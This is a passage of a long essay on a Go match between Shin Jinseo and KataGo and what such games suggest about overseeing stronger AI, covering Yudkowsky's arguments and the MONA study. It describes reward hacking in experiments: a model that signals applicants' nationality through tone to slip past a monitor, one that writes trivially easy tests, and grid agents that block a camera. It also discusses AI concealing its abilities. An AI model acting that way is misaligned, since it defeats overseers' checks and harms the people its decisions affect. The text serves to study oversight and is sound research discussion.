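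Shin said afterwards that the move alone "may have been about a one-point mistake", but that it had made a month of preparation useless. In the bell-curve model, a lead of 18.5 points and a 99 per cent chance of winning imply a standard deviation of about 8 points. Losing one more point would lower KataGo's chances from about 1.0 to 0.7 per cent. Shin may therefore have been right about the move, even though it helped to beat him.

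KataGo could not have chosen the move to spoil Shin's preparation, because it had no information about it. With the handicap setting off, nothing in KataGo's objective rewards a surprise, and the score utility penalises losing a point. Morse said the slight randomness in KataGo's search could in theory have produced the move, but considered this astoundingly unlikely. The opening is the best evidence that the handicap setting was on, at least in game 1.

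According to Morse, Shin took the move as a sign that KataGo would play to exploit him. He defended too much, then felt he had to become too aggressive. His mistake at move 90 made the game roughly even. At move 102 he tried to surround White's large central group, but KataGo saved it and later captured five black stones in the lower right. Shin resigned after 245 moves, with KataGo ahead by 28.8 points. He played on for more than 100 moves after the failed attack, perhaps partly because the match rules restricted early resignations.

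### Game 2: a memorised quarter of the board

Two days later, KataGo invaded the lower-right corner early, and Shin steered the game into the "flying knife", a long corner sequence that professionals have studied with engines for years. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that Shin chose a complex variation although simpler ones were available. By move 53, about five minutes into the game, the two sides had settled a quarter of the board.

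Both sides were playing moves that KataGo rates as about even, so Shin kept nearly all of his lead. He had also played 26 of his 145 moves from memory. He lost 14 points over the game, or about 0.12 for each of the other 119 moves. At that rate, the memorised moves saved him roughly three points in a game he won by 4.5.

Morse thinks KataGo entered the sequence expecting it to be too complicated for Shin. That is hard to reconcile with his view that the handicap features were turned down, because KataGo normally models its opponent as equally strong. An even sequence uses up part of the board where a weaker player might have made mistakes, but only a program that allows for a weaker opponent would count this as a loss.

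Shin had promised to avoid fighting, but in the middle game he cut White's central stones in two. Korea JoongAng Daily puts the cut at move 102, but Asia Today puts it at move 160 and International Business Times puts it after move 150. Move 102 is probably a mix-up with the failed attack in game 1.

Asia Today reports that the cut raised Shin's lead from six points to eight but lowered his win probability from 99 to 98 per cent. In the bell-curve model, these rounded figures imply that the standard deviation rose from about 2.6 to 3.9 points. A program maximising its win probability would have rejected the cut.

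Shin called it the winning move, and he may have been right. By then he had lost 12.5 points of his original 18.5-point lead in 80 moves. If he had kept losing points at even half that rate, another 65 moves would have reduced his six-point lead to about one. The 99 per cent estimate assumed equal players and so did not account for this steady loss, which made two more points worth more to Shin than the estimate suggested. He also had time to read the fight, and said he would not have cut if he had been short of time.

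KataGo's counterattack lowered Shin's estimated chance of winning to 89 per cent. Seoul Shinmun's *역시 ‘신공지능’! 최강 바둑 인공지능 꺾었다* (2026) says KataGo complicated the centre with moves 197 and 199, and Shin took control by abandoning three stones there. He told reporters that at one point he had thought he was losing.

### Game 3: spending the lead

In the last game, KataGo began on a different corner point. Shin thought for about two minutes and played a reply he had prepared. He explained in Seoul Shinmun's *AI로 AI 잡았다… 승률 99% 끝까지 지킨 '신공지능'* (2026) that he chose it because KataGo always seemed to continue from it in much the same way. By about move 80 he had built a huge area from the top of the board to the centre, and he won by 11.5 points after 221 moves. The Korea Times reports that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95 per cent, while the Korean-language newspapers put it at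 99 per cent throughout.

Shin did not always play the move KataGo rated best. The professional Park Jung-sang, who commentated on the game, said that Shin knowingly accepted a small loss in the upper right so that less could go wrong (Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). Morse saw him do this throughout the game, letting his lead shrink slightly in exchange for simpler positions.

A made-up example shows why this can work. Suppose Shin has 80 moves left to play. A sharp line leaves him 15 points ahead, but he then loses an average of 0.2 points per move to KataGo. A quiet line leaves him 12 points ahead, and he then loses an average of only 0.05 points per move.

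| | Lead now | Later losses | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp line | 15 | 16 | Loses by 1 |
| Quiet line | 12 | 4 | Wins by 8 |

KataGo's score estimate would show the quiet move as a three-point mistake, since it assumes that two equal players will finish the game.

Shin was ahead when he played these slack moves, but they differ from many of AlphaGo's. AlphaGo often gave up points in the endgame for no apparent gain in safety. Shin did so to get positions he could handle, and he counted the score repeatedly to check how many points he could give up. Wu had described this style in January 2020 in the forum thread *KataGo new run*, where he guessed that KataGo, when it plays the weaker side with a large lead, makes solid moves and gives up small advantages that only sharp play would keep.

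The table shows how quickly Shin's lead shrank in each game.

| Game | Final margin | Points lost from 18.5 | Shin's moves | Loss per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −28.8 when he resigned | 47.3 | 122 | 0.39 |
| 2 | +4.5 | 14 | 145 | 0.10 |
| 3 | +11.5 | 7 | 110 | 0.06 |

The seven points Shin lost in game 3 include both those he gave up on purpose and those he lost by accident, and only he could say which were which. He said it had been very hard to abandon his own way of playing and defend purely to win.

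### Why KataGo did not gamble

After game 3, Shin said that "AI's weakness seems to be that it is too perfect" and that even when it is behind, "it doesn't take desperate risks". His remark fits that game better than game 2, in which KataGo complicated the position. But no report of the match describes KataGo making easily refuted threats like those AlphaGo made once it was losing game 4 to Lee.

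The score utility probably explains part of the difference. Suppose KataGo is 18.5 points behind with a standard deviation of 8 points, as at the start of each game. A gamble that loses another five points on average but widens the standard deviation to 12 raises its win probability from 1.0 to 2.5 per cent. A program that counts only wins should take the gamble. With the score utility weighted at 0.5, as in the first days of Wu's training run, losing those five points lowers KataGo's utility as much as losing about 3.3 percentage points of win probability. KataGo would therefore not take the gamble, even though the size of a loss did not matter in the match.

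AlphaGo's threats, by contrast, were errors rather than sound gambles. Better prediction of the opponent's replies would have prevented them, but a score utility might not have if each lost only a point or two. In the earlier example, if 2 per cent of playouts ignored the threat instead of 8, its average win probability would fall from 10 per cent to 4.7, just below the quiet move's 5. KataGo's stronger network may therefore matter as much as its objective.

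Training against an equal opponent cannot explain the contrast, because AlphaGo also trained against itself, but it does help to explain why KataGo set few traps for a human. Such training does little to encourage a trap that would fail against a copy of the program, even if Shin might fall into it. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says he named the program after the kata of martial arts, sequences that people practise without an opponent.

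The handicap setting is meant to correct this. If it was off, KataGo played more tamely than it could have, and Shin's remark reflects the settings of one match more than a general weakness of AI. Morse thinks KataGo might have won game 2 with the setting on.

All these explanations are inferences from KataGo's design and the reported moves. KataGo is free to download, so anyone could test them by replaying the critical positions with the score utility removed or the handicap setting on and checking whether its moves change. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

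### How much the result means

Experts disagreed about how impressive the two wins were. Asia Today reported that some ranked the first win close to Lee's win over AlphaGo. Shin rejected the comparison and said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. A week after the match, Kim wrote in *신진서의 승전보 다시 읽기* that some people called Shin's victory engineered because the terms favoured the human, but he believed that humans had clearly narrowed the gap.

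The terms favoured Shin. According to Efimenko (2026) in *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, a course published in September on the games, the organisers intended the handicap and extra time to give both sides a roughly equal chance. A 2–1 result is what one would expect if they succeeded, but three games are too few to establish that they did. A player with a one-in-three chance in each game would win at least two of three about 26 per cent of the time. With a 10 per cent chance per game, the rate Morse gives for professionals against FineArt, a player would do so only 3 per cent of the time. Shin's chances on these terms were therefore probably better than those professionals' chances, but they could still have been well below even.

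Morse called the 11.5-point win "absolutely absurd". Shin lost only seven points in the whole game, about the value of komi, but this doesn't show that he could have kept a game without a handicap close. Morse raised that possibility and immediately added that he didn't really believe it. Shin lost so little because his lead let him keep the game simple. In an even game he would have had to seek out the complications he was avoiding.

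Park Jung-sang thought the match showed how much people had learned from engines. He said even three stones would have been difficult without the past ten years of study. The match included no professional who lacked that study for comparison, but game 2 gives his view some support, since Shin could not have played the flying knife so accurately without it. Shin also won without the ring attack that amateurs have used against KataGo. Morse said the attack played no part in the match and that its obvious versions no longer work, but Wu says in the Go Magic interview that the underlying problem remains unsolved.

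Morse had heard that the sponsors hope to hold the match every year. If next year's KataGo has its handicap setting on and can search during Shin's turns, a match at the same two-stone handicap will be a harder test of his quiet style.

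## What AlphaGo was taken to show about judging a stronger optimiser

When Yudkowsky suggested that AlphaGo's boards only looked even, he was mainly using the match to illustrate how people should judge any optimiser, meaning a system that searches for the best way to reach a goal, once it searches better than they do. He wrote the post after two games, and most of his conclusions depended on AlphaGo being far stronger than Lee. After game 4 he added that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", playing mostly odd moves that were too clever for people to follow and a few that really were stupid. Later Go programs make it possible to check his claims one at a time.

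### Solutions that drop what people expected

Yudkowsky's first claim was that the best solution to a problem may lack features that people thought essential. He calls one version of this edge instantiation, where the highest-scoring solution lies at some strange extreme. In *Edge instantiation*, he imagines an agent whose goal is met once a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water. Extra water earns nothing, but the agent floods the room because it can raise the probability that the cauldron is full from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by building helpers that keep refilling it.

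AlphaGo's objective had the same all-or-nothing form. In Yudkowsky's view, the feature that AlphaGo had dropped was a visible lead in territory.

This fits the moves that traded points for safety, but not the slack endgame moves that gained no safety, because nothing pushed the margin towards an extreme. It also doesn't fit move 37, a shoulder hit that KataGo favoured even though it takes the score into account.

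*Unforeseen maximum*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), describes a related idea. Designers care about *V* but give a system the goal *U*, because the best way they can think of to achieve *U* also serves *V*. The system then finds another option that scores higher on *U*. This is a problem only if that option scores much worse on *V*.

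Arbital's example is a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing sensory data, which he expected to produce science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could do better by building a device that encrypted simple streams of ones and zeros and then revealed the key, since each key would make random-looking data easy to compress.

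AlphaGo's slack play meets only half of this definition. Many people expected a strong program to pile up territory, but DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win, and a half-point win counted as much as any other. Nothing went wrong by its designers' own standard, which is a good objection to treating slack play as an example of a misaligned goal.

The same play would be a fault in a program for reviewing games, which is partly why Wu added the score to KataGo's objective. Yudkowsky predicts that such a patch will often move the best solution to another extreme. Wu avoided one such extreme, a program that chases enormous wins, by making the bonus for points level off. He could do so because in Go it is obvious what to add to the objective and how a program might overdo it. His success gives little reason to expect that patches will work where designers can't list everything they would mind losing.

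### Predicting the result but not the move

Someone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play equally well by making those moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* concludes that as a program gets stronger, people become less able to predict its actions and more confident of the result. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write a story about a character far more intelligent than himself. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the unpredictability of smarter systems as an impossibility result.

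The Deep Blue argument rules out predicting every move a stronger player makes, but someone could still predict many of them. Shin Jinseo, for example, could predict KataGo's move in more than a third of positions just by choosing the move he would play himself.

Confidence that AlphaGo would win was mostly justified too, as the 60 consecutive wins by its Master version showed. But whether such confidence is justified depends on the opponent. Despite its strong record, KataGo lost about 97% of its games against a program trained to attack it.

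Arbital also compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities that an observer would give to Deep Blue's moves. Both programs surprise the observer equally often. A surprising move should raise the observer's estimate of Deep Blue's chances, because Deep Blue probably found something good, but it should lower the observer's estimate of RandomBlue's chances.

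Redmond's reaction to move 37 shows the difference. He first suspected an error in relaying the move, which would have made it more or less random, but a move that AlphaGo had chosen deserved a second look. But AlphaGo also played surprising moves late in game 4, and those were bad. It usually behaved like Deep Blue and occasionally like RandomBlue, and observers could not tell which from their surprise alone.

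A system can be unpredictable even if it is worse than people overall. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a program that searches options people don't usually consider. The attacking program, for example, found a way to beat KataGo that nobody had noticed, but it still lost to beginners.

### Moves that make no sense even when people see them

Yudkowsky then makes the stronger claim that people sometimes could not have recognised a good solution even if someone had shown it to them. Alignment Forum's *strong uncontainability* illustrates this with a person from the tenth century who sees the plans for an air conditioner. More time to think would not help, because the machine relies on a relation between pressure and temperature that the person has never heard of.

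Go has no such unknown relation. Its rules fit on a page, and Yudkowsky accepted that superhuman Go moves therefore involve less "magic" than future technology would. At move 37, the experts lacked an accurate sense of which shapes would turn out well. They could acquire some of that sense by study, as the four grandmasters apparently did with AlphaZero's chess puzzles.

Go weakens one argument against strong uncontainability. According to the Alignment Forum entry, doubters often point to how well we know a domain. We know enough chemistry, for instance, to be sure that no agent, however clever, can turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. But professionals knew every rule of Go and still misjudged the shoulder hit. An observer who knows the rules can work out what a program cannot do, but is much less able to judge which of the permitted plans will work.

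### Losing without knowing it

Yudkowsky also took the match to show that when you face a smarter opponent, you don't always know "that you've lost, or that anything is even wrong ...". The commentary on game 2 supports this, but game 3 does not. The stronger side can also misjudge its position. KataGo often rated itself almost certain to win until just before it lost a ring of stones.

Yudkowsky distinguished this from deception. He wrote that AlphaGo's underplayed strength "isn't deliberate… probably", because the program seemed to have no model of its human opponent. He added "probably" because DeepMind might have tuned the match version against human players. He did worry about deception by more capable systems, since an AI that noticed a conflict between its goals and its programmers' would have a reason to conceal its abilities until it was almost certain to succeed.

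Later evidence supports his reading of AlphaGo. Its objective didn't reward looking weak, and DeepMind's team could see its estimate of its own chances. The commentators were puzzled because they couldn't see that estimate. An overseer (whoever is responsible for judging a system's choices) would have a much harder task if the system had an incentive to make the estimate misleading, and none of these Go matches tested that.

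### Presuming that the program is right

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent instrumentally efficient relative to a person if its strategy always achieves the agent's goal at least as well as any strategy the person can think of. The agent may still make errors, but the person can't systematically predict them.

Yudkowsky compared judging AlphaGo's moves to predicting share prices. Prices can be badly wrong, but someone who claims to know which large companies' shares will rise by 10 per cent next month is almost certainly mistaken. Similarly, he argued, if an expert prefers move X and AlphaGo plays Y, we should conclude that X was worse than the expert thought or that Y was better. He laughed at the professionals who believed they had seen AlphaGo make mistakes.

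Some of those professionals were right, because AlphaGo did misplay the fight in which it lost a group in game 5, and its failed threats in game 4 were as bad as they looked. The ring attack contradicts the claim even more directly, because an amateur can predict KataGo's error and cause it again in the next game. Yet KataGo would have seemed efficient for about three years after 2019, since nobody had reported such an error. People's failure to find an exploitable mistake is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

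Yudkowsky thought that chess programs had left this flawed stage years earlier, and that the rule therefore applied to them "without amendment". The Arbital entry, however, says that even modern chess programs are not so strong that every apparent mistake must be secretly clever, and it applies the rule only to ordinary players.

Even that claim seems slightly too strong. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a fortress, a position in which White has extra pieces but cannot break through Black's defences. Black can move the king back and forth indefinitely. Beginners can see that White is stuck, but Stockfish, the leading chess engine, rates White as winning until its search reaches the draw under the fifty-move rule. One commenter explains that changes to Stockfish must pass tests in games against itself, and that detecting fortresses has not added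 enough strength to justify the extra complexity. KataGo's error about rings may have survived self-play for a similar reason.

Yudkowsky also advised people to stop explaining a superhuman program's moves by its habits, as in "it likes moving its queen". The only useful explanation would then be that the move leads to a win, as if a time machine had checked the future. AlphaGo's failed threats are a counterexample. Kierulf's account of the search predicts that a losing program will make such threats, which "because it leads to a win" would rule out. Yudkowsky said that anyone who could forecast a systematic difference of this kind would have found an inefficiency.

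What remains is a presumption in the program's favour, which evidence can overturn.

### How much an objection is worth

The strength of that presumption depends on how often the program errs and how often the expert objects. Suppose a program errs on 2 per cent of its moves. An expert objects to 80 per cent of the errors and to 10 per cent of the good moves. In 1,000 moves there are 20 errors, and the expert objects to 16 of them. The expert also objects to 98 of the 980 good moves. Of the 114 objections, 16 are correct:

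$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{objection})=\frac{16}{16+98}\approx 14\%$$

This expert is quite good, being eight times as likely to object to an error as to a good move. But good moves outnumber errors by 49 to 1, so about six in seven of the expert's objections are wrong. An objection still raises the chance that the move is an error from 2 per cent to 14, so a listener who ignored it would lose useful information.

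The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The expert in the next table always objects to 80 per cent of errors.

| Program's error rate | Good moves the expert objects to | Chance that an objection is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 1% | 62% |
| 20% | 10% | 67% |

The second row resembles Yudkowsky's picture of a program so strong that objections are nearly always wrong. In the third row, the expert objects only with concrete evidence, such as a refutation on the board. The last row might describe unusual positions, where the program errs far more often than its overall record suggests. KataGo's error rate in the ring positions was higher still, so an average rate for all positions would have misled anyone deciding whether to believe Pelrine.

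In March 2016, nobody knew how often AlphaGo erred or how often the commentators' objections to its moves were correct. The commentators had hardly any earlier AlphaGo games to study and no stronger program with which to check their objections.

### When deferring makes sense

A 14 per cent chance that the program is wrong can justify either deferring to it or stopping it, depending on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose first that the expert can replace any move in a Go game. Replacing an error gains 10 percentage points of win probability on average, and replacing a good move loses 3. If the expert replaces all 114 moves they object to, the 16 correct objections gain 160 points in total and the 98 mistaken ones lose 294, so the expert should leave the program alone.

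Now suppose that the system takes irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of an archive. The expert can't choose a better action but can pause the system while someone checks. A pause does 1 unit of harm and a wrong deletion does 100. Pausing after all 114 objections does 114 units of harm and, if the checks catch the 16 errors, prevents 1,600. Pausing is worthwhile whenever an error does more than about seven times as much harm as a pause, or about fourteen times as much if the checks catch only half the errors.

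The expert has the same knowledge in both cases. In Go, however, a player has to move before time runs out, and a bad move loses at most one game. Games also produce a long record from which to estimate error rates. An irreversible act may be the first of its kind, and a good record on routine actions would then be as poor a guide to it as KataGo's ordinary games were to how it handled ring-shaped groups of stones.

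An expert's silence doesn't guarantee that a move is sound either. The expert in the example raises no objection to 886 moves, and 4 of them are errors, or about one in 220. That rate is tolerable in a game, but with the archive, those four errors would be deletions that lose 400 units, more than three times the loss from all the pauses.

### Whether games are a good model for advanced AI

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman rejected the game analogy in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They argue that the real world is too chaotic for long, intricate plans to be as valuable as they are in chess, and that beyond some point extra intelligence no longer improves a forecast. They add that people will have AI tools of their own when they face a powerful AI, whereas Lee Sedol faced AlphaGo alone.

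KataGo's history supports their point about tools, because Pelrine learned the ring attack from a program built to find KataGo's weaknesses. Their point about chaos is harder to test with a board game, which has fixed rules and no hidden events.

Barak and Edelman compare two ways for a company to use AI. An AI adviser proposes a decision and explains how it would improve something people can measure, such as market share. An AI chief executive follows a long-term strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice justified only by an enormous tree of variations. People would have to trust it blindly, and Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would. Go professionals already copy engine moves they don't understand, but they have seen the engines win thousands of games. A company's strategy may take years to produce a result, and people may then disagree about what caused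 it.

It may be harder for an AI to outplan people in the real world than it was for AlphaGo in Go, because the real world has no fixed rules. But people would also find it harder to learn whether the AI's strange decisions had been good, since there would be no agreed score at the end.

The argument has continued in the debate over whether AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor claimed in a 2025 essay. They accept that in chess a person working with an AI "can hardly do better than simply deferring" to it, and attribute this mainly to speed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan lists chess as a task where computation limits people, writing as one with intrinsic limits, and medical research as one limited by missing knowledge. He concludes that "most tasks aren't like chess".

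*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that people have underestimated machines in this way before. The chess master David Levy won a ten-year bet in 1978 that no computer would beat him, then predicted in 1996 that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch. Until at least 2017, he argued that a person and a computer together were stronger than any computer alone, although according to the essay the person had stopped contributing around 2013. The essay also argues that humans are limited by more than speed. It cites protein structure prediction, where human methods had levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy and DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90.

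Wu's view that move 37 was hard to judge, not hard to calculate, gives this reply some support from games. If he is right, even Go is less purely computational than Narayanan's classification of chess suggests. But the rings and fortresses are evidence against the view, which both sides seem to accept for chess, that people can only defer to the program. A person who cannot improve a program's moves in ordinary games may still notice the rare position that it evaluates wrongly.

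*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* takes a position between the two, arguing that chess engines are dramatically better than people but not "lightyears ahead" the way computers are at multiplication, because chess depends partly on patterns that human brains handle well. Shin's match fits this, since two extra stones and plenty of time were enough to make him competitive. On this view, the size of the gap depends on the task, so a program's lead in one game is a poor guide to its lead elsewhere.

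Advanced AI might be dangerous even if people could often catch its mistakes. A commenter on Arbital's efficiency entry objects that arguments about AI risk rarely need a system that is smarter than people in every way, since the safety problem looks much the same when it is smarter in only some. The Stockfish essay reaches a similar conclusion from the fortress. It rates Stockfish at 3700, more than 800 points above the human record, and recognising that the fortress is a draw does not help anyone beat the program from the usual starting position.

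## Ways to supervise a system whose choices people cannot judge

An overseer whose objections are right only one time in seven, like the expert in the earlier example, needs a better method than instinct. Researchers have tried checking only the results, rewarding only steps that look good in advance, requiring explanations that a weaker checker can follow, and having strong advisers argue before a weak judge. The second and third methods have the best evidence.

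### Checking only the result

AlphaGo's training used an outcome-based reward, which scores only the final result. Nobody had to approve move 37, because the rules of Go determine who won. A game also ends within hours, a program can play millions of them, and a loss harms nobody. Few other tasks have all these advantages.

Even in Go, the official result can differ from what people mean by winning. The first program trained to attack KataGo won by making it pass early, under a scoring rule that human players would have ignored.

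Outside games, mathematics is probably the closest parallel to Go, because a computer can check some proofs. In the programming language Lean, a proof is written in steps small enough for a short, well-tested program to verify. Someone who trusts that program does not need to follow the argument, just as a spectator who understood none of the moves in a Go game can still count the score at the end.

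In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems, found by an internal version of its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each argument. Quartz (2026) reports that the files contain no "sorry", the word that marks a skipped step in Lean.

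A reader still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians meant. Suppose a model must prove that every object of some kind has a certain property, but a mistake in the formal definition means that no object fits it. The statement is then true simply because there are no objects to contradict it, and Lean accepts a proof of a line or two. An extra axiom, which Lean takes as given, can have the same effect. If a model writes both the statement and the proof, a reward for passing Lean's check also rewards mistakes like these. Comparing a statement with the original question is still much less work than checking the proof, since the ten results in August filled 249 pages.

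OpenAI's next release was harder to check. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation that gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version (Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026)). OpenAI acknowledged that some of the results without one could be flawed.

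The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, and a representative said that it had published about half the results without full verification. The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the release, which is a minimum because it covers only what OpenAI found and announced within about a day. A complete formal proof in Lean should have exposed the sign error, because Lean would have rejected the incorrect step.

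Without a formal proof, somebody has to judge whether a system's argument is correct. In February, OpenAI tried its model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems posed by leading experts. After expert feedback, OpenAI thought at least five of the model's attempts were probably correct, but it also rejected one that it had been confident about (Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*).

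Experts may not have enough time to check the results. If a specialist needs 40 hours for each family of results, the 58 per cent without a Lean version, about 216 families, would take 8,640 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work. OpenAI estimates that an average result took the model the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays an article from The Conversation in which the writer describes a senior colleague's attempt to read the solution to a problem that had long interested him. The colleague found it so unclear that he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee. A Lean proof could settle whether the result was true without making the solution any clearer.

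Formal checking is at least quick. In September, OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Its model worked for 88 hours and then spent another 17 formalising and verifying the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. But the result of a medical treatment may take years to appear. A reward based on that result can improve the next system, but it comes too late to prevent harm from the present one.

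### Approving steps in advance

An approval-based reward scores each step by whether an overseer judges it good in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training rule in *MONA* and tested it at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They were especially concerned with hacks that take several steps, each of which may look harmless to an overseer who does not see where they lead.

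Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action that maximises the present reward plus everything it can expect to earn later:

$$r_t+\mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1}+r_{t+2}+\cdots\right]$$

MONA, which stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", removes the later rewards and adds an approval term:

$$r_t^{I}+r_t^{A}$$

Here *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward, and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps the overseer finds promising. It gets no extra reward when a plan works for reasons the overseer cannot see.

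### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues built three small environments in which cheating takes more than one step. In two of them, they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller language models.

In the first environment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length.

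Suppose the task is to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides. The model can write ten correct tests that all use such triangles. A program that always answers "yes" would pass all ten. The table compares these easy tests with varied ones, using invented scores and the study's weight of 0.1 for the quality of the tests.

| | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
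| Varied tests | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Easy tests | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because it counts the total. MONA counts only the first column when training the model to write tests, so easy tests have no advantage. In the experiment, the ordinarily trained model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer. It scored well on those tests but badly on a separate set it had not written. The MONA-trained model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate set.

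In the table, MONA makes the two kinds of test exactly equal but does not penalise the easy ones. The model's existing habits, even bad ones, may then determine its choice, as with AlphaGo's slack moves. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but does not guarantee that none will occur.

The second environment was a loan-approval task. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in that text. The researchers constructed the data so that the "correct" decision always matched nationality, with Welsh applicants accepted and English ones rejected, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A model that ignored nationality could be right about 70 per cent of the time at best.

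Ordinary training raised the model's score above the best possible without using nationality, and the monitor almost never flagged a problem. The model had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. A Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 got a favourable summary. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the model described the same finances as a cause for concern. The MONA-trained model scored close to the limit, and its decisions did not depend on nationality.

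In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still used tone instead. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training. The experiment therefore shows that a hidden code can emerge under ordinary training, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor caused it.

The third environment was a simple grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each block it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The game ended when the camera detected a block going in, so an agent could score twice by first blocking the camera's view. For example, pushing in one block in 10 steps would earn 0.90 points, while blocking the camera and pushing in both blocks in 25 steps would earn 1.75. Agents learned to block the camera under ordinary training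 but not under MONA.

In the grid, the researchers also varied how many steps ahead the training looked. Looking further ahead made cheating more likely. When they added random errors to the approvals, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task at all. But even with large errors, they found a setting at which the agent did the task well without cheating. That is encouraging, although in a real task nobody would know the right setting in advance.

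The overseer's approval of a step must not depend on what happens after it, because the overseer would then be judging results again. In one version of the loan test, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each case and used the result as the approval. The first model soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to the biased decision, and the hack returned.

MONA earned less measured reward than ordinary training in all three environments. But it did better at the real goal on the programming task, and the reward it lost on the loan task had come from discrimination. The tests are small, and the researchers designed them so that cheating would earn more reward. They also tried an auction in which two agents could profit by colluding, but ordinary training never settled on collusion, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

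MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into one step, such as flattering a user or writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues thought that systems in early 2025 did not need MONA and recommended better monitoring first.

### Why an approval rule could exclude move 37

Farquhar and colleagues write that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because its benefits surprised people. Suppose the overseer is a professional player in 2016 who thinks that a conventional move gives Black a 55 per cent chance of winning and that move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line, gives 50 per cent. MONA would train the program to play the conventional move even if the program's own search showed that the shoulder hit won more often, because the training would not use that information.

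According to Wu, this would have lowered AlphaGo's win probability very little, because several other moves were about as good. Repeated exclusions would lower it more. If an approval rule excluded the best move 20 times in a game and each exclusion lowered the win probability by half a percentage point, the total loss would be about 10 percentage points.

The same overseer would also have prevented some bad moves. Professionals would probably not have approved the failed threats that AlphaGo made while losing game 4, and a beginner might have told KataGo to save its ring of stones. Whether requiring approval makes a Go program weaker overall depends on how many good surprising moves the overseer blocks for each bad one. It would almost certainly make AlphaGo weaker in ordinary positions.

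A program trained this way could still become stronger than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approvals equal an expert's true prospects after each move, the program will do at least as well as the expert. It could do better because it can compare all the legal moves, while a person considers only a few. But the guarantee requires accurate approvals, and a professional in 2016 could offer only an opinion of the shoulder hit.

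Better overseers would reject fewer moves. A professional who has spent ten years studying engine games might well approve the shoulder hit. KataGo could act as the overseer, since its policy gives the move a probability of about 25 per cent, but it would also approve leaving a doomed ring of stones undefended. Farquhar and colleagues suggest having a research team or a prediction market make the judgement, but warn that the overseer must then consider whether those predictors care about the right thing. In the loan office, for example, traders betting on the final reward might notice the hidden nationality and rate the summary highly because of it.

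The system could also explain each step before the overseer judges it. This would help with moves that are good for reasons people can follow, but it would give the system an incentive to be persuasive.

### Explanations that a weaker checker can follow

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied that problem using school maths questions in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call a solution legible if a reader can check it and would notice any errors.

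A language model from the GPT-4 family was first trained only to reach the right answer. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

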